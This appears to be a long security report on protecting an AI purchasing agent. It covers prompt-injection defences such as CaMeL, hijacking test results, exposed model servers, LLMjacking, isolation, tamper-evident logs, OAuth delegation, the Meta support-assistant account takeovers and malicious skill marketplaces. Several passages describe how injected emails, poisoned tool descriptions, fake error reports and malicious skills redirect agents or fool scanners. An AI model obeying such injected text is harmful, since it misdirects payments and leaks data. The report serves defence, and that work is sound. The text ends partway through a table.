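The email can still contain false information. If a fraudulent supplier offers bearings at half the usual price, the program will choose that quote unless another rule limits orders to approved suppliers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three more gaps: trust in the initial prompt, manipulated output, and side channels. An employee who pasted a supplier's message into the request would give it the same authority as their own words. An observer might learn something about confidential values through a side channel such as the program's running time.

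### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. But Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Anyone reporting a score for CaMeL therefore needs to specify whether the policy checks were on.

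*SPA* (2026) tests a similar system that plans before it reads untrusted data and then tracks the data's origin. Adding the tracking reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks the system completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, because the checks rejected about half of its plans, typically for passing untrusted tool output to a sensitive tool. An employee's request to "pay the attached invoice" would require the purchasing agent to do the same.

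Planning first provided most of the security. Without tracking, only four attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task, and with tracking none of 949 did. For many agents, that small gain wouldn't justify losing almost half of the completed tasks. A payment agent is different because the manufacturer has most reason to fear an attack on one argument of a legitimate call.

How much usefulness an agent loses may also depend on how designers build the checks. Garby and Gordon wrote their own programming language for agents, in which the labels are always on. On the banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL without its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also proved a noninterference theorem for the language, which means, roughly, that untrusted data can't influence results that should depend only on trusted data. The comparison covers only one set of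 tasks and the researchers' own system, but it suggests that checks don't have to halve an agent's usefulness.

### Better models or architectural limits

Recent tests suggest that models are rapidly getting better at resisting hijacking. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to hijack, and that turning on step-by-step reasoning in one small model raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. A year later, in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% against the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% against Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. If this progress continues, better models could give companies most of the protection without any loss of usefulness.

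Supporters of architectural limits want a rule that holds even when the model is fooled. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, complained of "alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution" in the previous two and a half years. The best models have become much harder to hijack since that article appeared in April 2025, but progress has been uneven. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks on Mistral Large 3 succeeded 43.7% of the time, twice the rate for its predecessor.

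Some attacks also seem to depend little on how capable the model is. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a version of MCP that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Two attacks that exploited the way pages register tools worked every time on older models, and 94% and 100% of the time on newer ones. Attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions were mostly less effective on the newer models.

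The disagreement is largely about how often an attacker can try and how much harm one success does. A failure rate of 0.4% may be acceptable for an agent that summarises catalogues, since an occasional bad summary does little harm. It is much harder to accept for an agent that handles payments of up to €20,000, when a fraudster can send a new email every day.

The manufacturer can combine approaches within the same agent, relying on a resistant model to read and compare quotes while enforcing a fixed rule that account numbers come only from the supplier register. The rule adds little work when dealing with regular suppliers, because their details rarely change. An employee must add each new supplier's account by hand and should confirm the number by phone, because a fraudster who can't fool the agent may try to fool the employee instead.

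## Weaknesses in hosting, isolation and monitoring

Software on a server enforces the rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register. An intruder who takes over that server can delete the rule or use the agent's payment token directly.

### What the agent runs on

Suppose the manufacturer uses a commercial model over the internet for the agent's reasoning and runs a small open model on its own hardware to read scanned invoices. The agent then depends on six kinds of infrastructure.

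| Part | What it does | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Loads the invoice model's weights and answers requests | Free computing power, the text of every invoice, and a chance to change the answers |
| Gateway | Passes requests to commercial model providers through one address | The company's keys for all those providers |
| Container or virtual machine | Runs the agent's framework and skills apart from other software | The files and access tokens the agent is using |
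| Orchestrator | Starts, stops and updates containers across many servers | The power to replace the agent's software everywhere |
| Secret store | Gives programs their passwords and access tokens | Access to every account whose secrets the store will release |
| Log system | Records prompts, tool calls and errors | Confidential prices, and perhaps the power to change evidence |

Gateways attract attackers because they hold so many keys. Censys (2026), an internet-scanning company, notes that one break-in at LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, exposes the keys for every provider behind it. Attackers were already exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that let them send commands to its database without logging in. The number of LiteLLM gateways on the public internet nearly doubled in nine months. Malicious releases of gateway software are also a danger.

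Much of this software is new, and researchers are finding flaws in it quickly. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, about a third more than the year before.

### A memory leak in a model server

Ollama is a popular free program for running open models. In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* described a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that let an outsider read the server's memory without logging in. Ollama's model file loader could read past the end of the intended data and return whatever else was in memory. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

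According to Cyera, the leaked memory contained users' prompts, the operator's standing instructions and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include access tokens. The manufacturer's invoice model has no tools, but a break-in could still expose the payment token if someone had started the model server with the same settings as the rest of the agent. Each program should therefore receive only the secrets it needs.

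According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), Ollama released a fix on 25 February, ten weeks before Cyera published the details. Companies that updated in the meantime were safe from this flaw before most attackers could have known about it.

### How many servers are exposed

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, as SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains. Estimates of how many owners have done this vary widely.

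| Source | Ollama servers | How they were counted |
|---|---|---|
| Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | One day in September 2025 |
| SentinelLABS, with Censys | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once in 293 days |
| insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) | Over 25,000 | One search in April 2026 on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices |
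| Cyera | About 300,000 | An estimate published in May 2026 |

The SentinelLABS figure is much higher than the one-day count partly because it includes servers that soon disappeared. Of the servers it counted, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while 13% accounted for almost 76% of all sightings. Censys halved its count by removing machines that ran more than 45 services, because they were probably honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers). It then sent two harmless questions to each of the remaining 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

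Cyera's estimate looks too high. In July 2026, Censys found 267,915 internet addresses running any of 44 AI products, including many that weren't Ollama.

*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of servers running the 44 products rose by 63% from October 2025 to July 2026. The largest share, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, which connects companies' agents to other services and stores the credentials for those services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran one affected by at least one critical vulnerability. But a version number doesn't prove that an attack would work, and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Censys didn't establish that attacks on these servers would succeed.

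SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the Ollama servers advertised tool calling, which it rates as the most serious risk. But advertising tool calling doesn't show that a framework is in place to run the calls, so a stranger could probably take action through far fewer of these servers.

### Theft of paid model access

Attackers with no interest in a victim's data may still want its computing power. In what security companies call LLMjacking, they use an exposed server or a stolen key to run models at the victim's expense, or sell the access to others. Sysdig describes sellers who search for unprotected servers, test what each one can do, and offer access on Telegram and Discord.

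Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that LLMjacking attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) cites Google figures showing that some victims incurred over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total before the access ended. One service, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026) cites half a million requests in eight hours, or about 17 per second.

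According to Red Sky Alliance, a call to Amazon's model service that uses a stolen but valid identity is indistinguishable from a legitimate one. Unusual call volume is easier to notice. A purchasing agent that usually makes a few thousand calls a day should not need to make 17 a second. The gateway can refuse the excess calls immediately, whereas a billing alert may arrive hours later.

A spending limit caps the loss, but a thief who uses up the limit also stops the agent from working. If each program had its own key and spending limit, the theft of the invoice reader's key would at least not shut down purchasing.

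### Degrees of isolation

Isolation limits what an intruder can reach after taking over one program. If the script in the quote-comparison skill is malicious, the damage it can do depends on what it shares with the machine that runs it, known as the host.

| Isolation | What the script shares with its host | What lets it out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The kernel (the core of the operating system), the network and usually the files | Often nothing more than running under the same user account as other programs |
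| Container | The kernel | A flaw in the kernel or container software, or a careless setting |
| MicroVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel | The hardware and the hypervisor, which divides the hardware between virtual machines | A flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware |
| Separate cloud account | Mainly the cloud provider's own systems | Credentials that work in both accounts, or a flaw at the provider |

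A container gives the script its own view of the files and running programs, but the script's requests still go to the host's kernel. An administrator can also undo the isolation by giving the container access to the host's files or to the container software's controls. A microVM gives the script its own kernel, but it uses more memory and, in many setups, makes graphics processors harder to use. MicroVMs therefore suit short scripts better than model servers.

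A separate account restricts the credentials available to the script but doesn't isolate its code. If the account has no access to the payment system, the script can't get the payment token even if it escapes completely to the host. The manufacturer can combine the two protections by running skills in microVMs inside such an account.

There is less evidence on how well these measures work for agents in practice. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) recommends sandboxes (restricted environments for running code), divided networks and tamper-proof logs. It checks its framework by matching the layers to a standard list of attack tactics, which shows which control is meant to address each tactic but not how often the control succeeds.

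### Why outbound network rules matter

File permissions can stop the agent from reading payroll records, but they must let it read suppliers' prices because it needs those to do its job. To steal the prices, an attacker must also get them out of the company. Rules on outbound connections can block that step, even when the attacker fully controls a program that is allowed to read the data.

The safest rule blocks every destination that isn't on a short list. The agent's server needs to contact the model provider, the mailbox, the accounts system and the payment system, while the quote-comparison script needs no connection. The same rule also stops some attacks. Tenet's fake error reports contained instructions for coding agents to install a package from the internet. The installation would have failed on a machine that could download packages only from the company's own approved collection.

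The host or the network should enforce the rule, because an intruder inside the container could change a rule enforced there. The list should also exclude the cloud provider's metadata service unless a program needs it. This service, reached at an internal address, can give temporary credentials to any program on the machine that requests them.

Outbound rules have gaps, though. The purchasing agent has to email suppliers, so confidential prices can leave in an email unless the framework also checks the recipients. In EchoLeak, the employee's program contacted the attacker's address, so rules on the server alone would not have helped. The rules have to cover every program that acts on the agent's output.

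### Protecting weight files

If the manufacturer trained its invoice model on its own contracts, an attacker who steals the weight file may learn something about them. An attacker who can replace the file can also install a backdoor. To detect a replacement, the model server can compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with a saved hash of the original file that the server can't alter.

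Encrypting a model's weights protects them if a disk or backup is stolen, but not on a running server, which has to decrypt them to use them. The company hosting the model can store the master copy in a separate account, let only the model server read it, and limit how fast data can leave the network.

Speed limits on outgoing data protect large models much better than small ones. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up 2,000. At 10 megabits per second, sending the smaller file would take about three and a half hours, and sending the larger one more than 18 days. A thief can shrink either file to about a quarter of its size by storing each parameter in four bits, usually with some loss of quality. That leaves under an hour to notice the theft of the smaller model and more than four days for the larger one.

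### Logs as a target

A complete record of a tool call would help the manufacturer investigate a fraudulent payment, but it can also include information useful to a thief, such as the access token, the supplier's bank details and the text of a contract. Huang also warns that the monitoring tools themselves may contain malicious code.

Redaction removes sensitive details before the software writes the log entry. Simple patterns can find tokens and account numbers, which have a known format, but are likely to miss a confidential price in the middle of a sentence. Removing too much makes the log useless. For account numbers, the software can instead record a keyed hash, a code that only someone with a secret key can recompute. Investigators can then see that two payments went to the same account without the log revealing the number.

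Monitoring products often hold credentials as well. In June 2025, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw it called AgentSmith in LangSmith, a service for testing and monitoring agents. An attacker could publish an agent in LangSmith's public library that was configured to send its traffic through the attacker's server. A user who tried the agent could unknowingly send the attacker their prompts, files and the key to their model account. LangSmith's developer, LangChain, had fixed the flaw in November 2024.

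Separate credentials limit this kind of damage. The monitoring system needs permission to read the agent's records but not to make payments, and the agent needs permission to add log entries but not to read or delete them. A key used only for testing should have a low spending limit.

Text in a log can also hijack an agent that reads it, as Tenet's fake error reports did. If a supplier's email causes an error, the error report may include text from the email. An agent that summarises errors for the manufacturer's engineers would then read that text, and this agent perhaps has more access than the purchasing agent. An agent that reads logs should treat them as outside content and should have no tools for changing the systems it examines.

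### Keeping a log that an intruder can't rewrite

An intruder who has misdirected a payment may try to erase the evidence. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let the programs that write to it change old ones. Linking the entries with hashes makes changes detectable. If rₙ is the nth entry and H is a hash function, the software stores a code with each entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Changing entry 5 changes h₅, which changes h₆ and every later code. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest code to another system. Anyone can then recalculate the chain and compare the result with that copy.

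The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If an intruder already controls the agent's server, they can record a normal payment while sending a different one. The payment system should therefore keep its own log, under credentials the agent doesn't have, so that investigators can compare the two.

An attacker can also stop the monitoring, for example by overwhelming the log system with requests. The company has to decide in advance what the agent will do if this happens. The agent can reasonably keep comparing quotes without a log, but it should stop making payments.

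### Misleading tests and misled guards

Before each update, the manufacturer tests whether the new version of the agent resists injected instructions. Those tests can give a falsely high score if the model has seen the questions and answers during training. This is called contamination. Suppose a model always passes the share c of tests that it has seen and passes the rest at its true rate, p. Its score will be:

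c + (1 − c)p

If a model's true rate is 60% and 40% of the tests leaked, its score is 76%. Contamination also distorts comparisons, because a weaker model that was exposed to more of the test can score higher than a stronger one.

A biased test can give misleading results even without a leak. For example, RAGuard's good results depended largely on test passages that copied the target question. Huang warns that someone could deliberately choose test cases that favour their own agent.

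A private test set built from the manufacturer's old invoices and emails helps with both problems. The manufacturer needs to add new cases as attacks change. It should also check how its model provider uses customers' data, because every test of a commercial model sends the questions to the provider.

An attacker who falsifies the fraud-screening agent's data can make a fraudulent payment look ordinary, or trigger so many alarms that employees stop checking them. The company can limit both problems by training the screening agent only on payments that a person has checked, and by giving it the payment record rather than the purchasing agent's explanation. Fixed payment limits should apply whatever the screening agent concludes.

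### What AI-Infra-Guard can find

AI-Infra-Guard, which Tencent's Zhuque Lab described in June 2026, is a free set of scanners for agent systems. Yang and colleagues argue that different layers require different kinds of evidence. For example, a server's version number may be enough to identify a known flaw, but measuring how often jailbreaks succeed against a model requires repeated trials.

| Layer | What AI-Infra-Guard does | Scope |
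|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Identifies software over the network and compares it with known flaws | 75 products, 1,443 vulnerability rules |
| Tools and protocols | Uses a language model to inspect MCP servers and skills | Ten kinds of flaw in MCP source code |
| Agent behaviour | Talks to a running agent and tries to make it misbehave | Data leaks, tool abuse, indirect injection and unauthorised access |
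| Model | Runs jailbreak tests and has another model judge the answers | Sixteen sets with about 7,200 prompts |

Yang and colleagues say that their rule counts describe "scope, not effectiveness", and they report measured detection rates only for the skill scanner. They tested the scanner with nine language models doing the analysis, three of which are shown in the table. The last column applies the measured rates to an imaginary marketplace of 1,000 skills, ten of which are harmful.

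| Model doing the analysis | Harmful skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | False alarms per 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% | 185 |

The scanner found almost all the harmful skills, but in a marketplace like this most of its warnings would be wrong. With Claude Opus 4.6, it would correctly flag about ten skills and wrongly flag 66. The published precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is much higher at 97% because most of the skills in the test were harmful. The full benchmark has 5,520 cases, but the rates for all nine models are consistent with a test of 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills, so Gemini's low false-alarm rate may rest on two mistakes. Zhuque Lab also built the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

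The infrastructure scanner can detect only products and flaws for which it has a rule. It labels its findings by strength of evidence. A verified finding means the scanner retrieved something sensitive, such as an exposed settings file. Other findings rely on the version number, or only on the product's name, and may be harmless.

The MCP inspector is instructed to report only flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network, so it omits some that matter to an intruder already inside. The skill scanner never runs the skills. It can flag a script that downloads a file, but it can't determine what that address will supply later.

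The behaviour tests take place entirely in conversation. They simulate a hostile document by pasting it into a message, which doesn't test how the purchasing agent handles a real email or a note planted weeks earlier. They also stop looking for a type of problem after confirming one case, so a short report doesn't mean the agent has few weaknesses. None of the four layers covers altered logs or false data given to a security agent.

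The scanner uses a language model to read untrusted text, so a malicious skill could contain instructions to report no problems. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to treat what it reads as data, and restrict which files it can open, but they don't report how often these defences work. The manufacturer should run the scanner on a machine with no access to the payment system, and have an employee decide whether to install a skill that passes.

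## Identity attacks and misuse of delegated authority

The purchasing agent needs credentials for the mailbox, accounts system and payment system, however well the manufacturer isolates its servers. An attacker who steals those credentials, or gets the agent to use them for someone unauthorized, doesn't have to break into a server.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Delegation lets one party use some of another's authority, as when an employee allows an agent to schedule payments. A delegated request involves both a person and a program, so a system that records only the person can't distinguish the agent's payments from those the employee made directly.

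### From consent to payment

OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorisation, lets a user delegate limited access without handing over a password. For the deposit on the ball bearings, it could work like this:

1. The employee signs in to the company's authorisation server, which issues access tokens, and consents to the agent scheduling supplier payments.
2. The authorisation server issues a token for one tool server, the MCP server connected to the payment system.
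3. The agent's framework sends this token with the tool call. The model never needs to read it.
4. The tool server checks the token, exchanges it for a second one meant for the payment system, and schedules the deposit.

The authorisation server signs both tokens, so the recipient can detect any change to their contents.

| Field | Token for the tool server | Token for the payment system | What goes wrong without it |
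|---|---|---|---|
| User | The employee | The employee | Nobody can trace the payment to a person or apply that person's limits |
| Agent | The purchasing agent | The tool server, acting for the purchasing agent | The employee appears to have paid in person |
| Audience | The tool server | The payment system | A service that receives the token can use it at other services |
| Scope | Supplier payments up to €20,000 | One deposit of €1,200 | The token may allow everything the employee can do |
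| Expiry | One hour | Five minutes | A stolen copy works until someone revokes it |

Many people give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards agency, calls this a common pattern and warns that it destroys accountability. Running an agent under an employee's local user account causes the same problem, because the agent impersonates the employee and has the same access.

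API keys, the fixed strings that many online services accept, are little better. They don't prove who is calling, they usually grant broad access, and people leave them in settings files and logs. The article also warns about MCP's elicitation feature, which lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. Under the protocol, developers should not request sensitive information this way, but an employee might still type a password if asked.

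### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a protected system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. According to Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy*, one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

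A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In one example, a user who couldn't write to a billing file got a compiler to do it. The operating system correctly found that the compiler could write to the file, but didn't check whether the user could. Nobody stole the compiler's credentials or impersonated it. GNU's *confused deputy* entry attributes the problem to separating designation from authorisation. Here, the user designated the file, but the authority to write to it came from the compiler.

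Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Under this scheme the user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file. The user had none for the billing file, so the trick would have failed.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies and recommends capabilities for agents too. Agents are even easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler took a file name from its user, while the purchasing agent takes names, account numbers and requests from everything it reads. A supplier could email a request for "the current bearing quotes" and receive its competitors' prices, which the agent can read but the supplier can't.

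To prevent this, the framework could answer each supplier's emails in a separate session, with a token that gives access only to that supplier's documents. But the agent needs all the prices at once to compare quotes, so the comparison should run in a session that can't send email.

### How attackers used Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media. On 31 May, word spread on Telegram that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account during a password reset, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Attackers used this to link their own addresses to other people's accounts and take them over. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

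Meta later notified the state of Maine that attackers had probably taken over 20,225 Instagram accounts (Roth, 2026, *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts*). The affected accounts had no two-factor authentication, a second sign-in check such as a code from a phone. The Obama White House account was defaced the same weekend, but Meta disputes that the attackers used this method there (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*).

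In its notice, Meta maintained that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to verify the email address properly. If so, the case closely resembles Hardy's. The assistant had authority over every account, the attacker had none over the victim's, and the software that made the change didn't check who the assistant was acting for.

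Training the model to resist prompt injection would probably not have helped, because adding an email address was part of the assistant's job. The software behind the assistant could have sent a code to the address already on file and refused any change until the user entered the code. The manufacturer needs a similar check when a supplier's agent asks to update the supplier's bank details.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

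An attacker who steals a token can use it directly and doesn't need to trick the agent. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft, the company behind an AI chat agent called Drift. They exported sales and support records from Salesforce accounts that business customers had connected to Drift. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

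The thieves took support cases, account records, user details and sales opportunities. They were looking for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that the thieves also used Drift tokens to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

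On 20 August, Salesloft published a notice asking customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. Salesloft did not mention in the notice that attackers had already stolen those tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned the public six days later. A customer who read only the first notice might have renewed the connection without checking what data had left the company.

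Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce. The tokens were genuine, so they passed Salesforce's checks. The theft shows the danger of letting one vendor hold working tokens for hundreds of customers. It isn't evidence about how easily attackers can hijack AI agents, because Drift's model played no known part in it.

### Broad grants, forwarded tokens and false Agent Cards

An over-broad grant gives an agent more authority than its task requires. Suppose the manufacturer's accounts system has only one role for finance staff, and the agent gets that role so that it can create orders. The role also lets it delete invoices. The agent might delete them by mistake, and an attacker who confuses the agent or steals its token could delete them too.

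Token passthrough happens when a tool server forwards the token it received to another service instead of obtaining a new one. In the example, this would work only if the payment system ignored the token's audience field and accepted a token meant for the tool server. The operator of a delivery-tracking server could then take the token the agent sent there and use it to make payments. The payment system's log would show the agent as the caller instead of the server that made the request.

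A false Agent Card instead deceives the purchasing agent about who it is connected to. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for communication between agents, including those of different companies. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, abilities, message address and required authentication. A fraudster can publish a card with a supplier's name and their own address. The connection may be encrypted and have a valid web certificate, but the certificate proves only who controls the address.

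A2A allows publishers to sign their cards. A signature helps only if the purchasing agent already has the supplier's key, since the fraudster can sign a card too. The manufacturer could record each supplier's key and web address in the supplier register, next to the bank account, and have the framework reject any agent that doesn't match the record.

### Tokens that are harder to steal and misuse

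In September, NIST (2026) finalised voluntary guidelines on protecting tokens, which it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidelines call for access tokens to expire within an hour and for services to reject any token that doesn't specify its audience. The guidelines also forbid writing tokens to logs.

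A one-hour limit on access tokens alone would probably not have stopped the Drift thieves, because they also had refresh tokens, which let an application obtain new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. An agent that works overnight needs a similar way to renew its access, so short-lived access tokens also require tight control over whatever renews them.

Binding a token to a cryptographic key makes a stolen copy much less useful, because having the token is no longer enough. With Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the agent's software creates a private key k and a matching public key K. The authorisation server puts a hash of K, H(K), in the token. For each request, the software then uses k to sign a short message:

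s = Sign(k, request method, web address, time, unique number)

The receiving service uses the public key K to check the signature and confirms that the hash of K matches the one in the token. It can also reject an old or repeated message. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a new signature without the private key k.

An intruder who controls the agent's server can still use it to sign requests. Storing the signing key in hardware that never releases it prevents the intruder from copying the key and signing requests after losing access to the server. In the Drift case, key binding would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the keys where the thieves couldn't use them.

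The authorisation server's signing key needs even stronger protection, because anyone who steals it can forge a token for any user with any scope. NIST and CISA wrote their guidelines partly in response to such a case. Foreign attackers obtained a consumer signing key that someone had exposed by mistake, forged tokens with it and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The guidelines tell operators of high-impact systems to replace signing keys at least every 90 days.

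### Recording both the user and the agent

The exchange in step 4 can follow an OAuth extension called Token Exchange. The tool server sends the authorisation server the token it received and proof of its own identity. The new token names the employee as the subject and the tool server as the current actor, and can list the purchasing agent as an earlier actor.

The authorisation server should give the new token no more authority than both the employee and the agent have:

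permissions of the new token ⊆ employee's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

If the employee may approve up to €50,000 and the agent up to €20,000, the token can allow at most €20,000. For this deposit, it should allow only €1,200. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the software request permission for a specific payment like this one instead of general permission to make payments.

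Delegation becomes harder to track when agents pass work to other agents. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a supplier's agent to arrange delivery, and that agent might ask a haulier's agent to book a lorry. NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in identities for software, warns that responsibility and the limits on authority can fragment along such a chain. A token can list the earlier actors, but under Token Exchange, services should treat that list as information and base access decisions on the current actor. The list is therefore more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the original authorisation along the chain and narrow it at each step.

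The agent also has to prove its own identity before it can receive a token. A stored password could be stolen. SPIFFE, a standard for workload identities, gives running software a cryptographic identity instead. Its companion program SPIRE can check which machine and container the software runs in before issuing a short-lived credential. This credential identifies only the software as a whole, so a malicious skill running in the same container as the framework may be able to obtain the same identity.

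Revocation is meant to end access before a token expires. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry date, so they keep accepting a revoked token. The payment system can check every token with the authorisation server, but this adds a short delay and makes payments depend on that server. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to wait until existing tokens expire. The manufacturer must also revoke the agent's refresh tokens and disable its workload identity, or the agent can get new tokens.

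### What MCP requires

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a developer can build a conforming server that accepts requests from anyone. The rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) follow OAuth for remote servers but have local servers take credentials from the environment. Those credentials can be the kind of fixed key that NIST criticises.

The July 2026 revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026) addresses the audience problem for servers that follow its authorisation rules. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must check that each token it receives is meant for it. The revision also forbids token passthrough. However, binding a token to an audience works only if the authorisation server supports it, and MCP doesn't control that server. WorkOS (2026), which sells authentication software, says the two audience requirements are still widely omitted.

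The revision also discourages letting any application register itself automatically with an authorisation server, and favours identifying an application by the web address of a document that describes it. This gives the authorisation server a domain to check, although a fraudster can own a domain too. Descope, another vendor, counts six new requirements in the revision and says they formalise what mature authorisation servers already do. Most of the remaining work is therefore in deployment. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that a company may have to coordinate the agent, the tool server and the authorisation server across several organisations.

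### What NIST has and hasn't settled

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* commits the agency to supporting industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The agency's planned guidelines are voluntary.

The identity work began earlier that month with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes testing existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, in a laboratory and publishing a practical guide. It consists mostly of questions, such as how to connect an agent's identity to the person who approved its action. Another is how to apply least privilege (giving a component only the access its present task needs) when nobody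 can fully predict what an agent will have to do.

The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would cover the purchasing agent but probably not an unknown supplier's agent. Starting there is reasonable because a company can control its own agents, but it leaves the problem of false Agent Cards for later.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In response to a separate NIST request for information on securing AI agents, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between what users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed. NIST followed the concept paper with the August article, which argues that most of these failures are old and that companies can already use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. In October, Booth and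 colleagues (2026) continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The September token guidelines cover tokens that agents use but not the wider risks of agent access, for which NIST and CISA were still developing guidance.

### When the right agent makes the wrong payment

If an injected instruction makes the purchasing agent pay €19,000 to a fraudster, every field in its token can still be correct. Authentication has also worked, because DPoP correctly confirms that the request comes from the agent's own software.

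In guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech, CISA and its partners warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit log. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and tightly limited privileges. These measures reduce the damage a compromised agent can do and make it easier to shut down, but they don't reveal which of its permitted actions are fraudulent.

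Asking the employee to approve every action isn't dependable either. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people approve requests automatically to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit the same habit by flooding people with sign-in prompts until they accept one. The manufacturer would do better to ask for approval only when a payment is unusual or goes to a new supplier.

A token that specifies the recipient's account can stop the theft, provided the authorisation server takes the account number from the supplier register and not from an email. Even then, the hijacked agent can order €19,000 of unneeded bearings from an approved supplier.

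## Malicious skills, plugins and agents in marketplaces

A manufacturer might install a quote-comparison skill from a public marketplace for its purchasing agent, knowing little about the skill's developer. The agent then follows the skill's instructions using the same access it has for every other task, so a harmful skill can misuse the agent's credentials without stealing them.

### From publication to update

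A skill's instructions are usually in a file called SKILL.md, in the same folder as any scripts. A plugin is a larger package that can combine skills with connections to tool servers. Some marketplaces also list complete agents, as LangSmith's public library did.

The table follows a skill from publication to update. Its details on scanning come from *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), for which the security company Trail of Bits tested the scanners on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw agents, and skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel.

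| Step | What happens | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer uploads the folder, or puts it on GitHub, where a directory finds and lists it | Often nobody, though ClawHub accepts only certain file types |
| Review | The marketplace scans the folder | On ClawHub, the malware-checking service VirusTotal and a language model; on skills.sh, scanners from three security companies |
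| Installation | The user adds the folder to the agent | The user, who may see only a description, an install count and a scan result |
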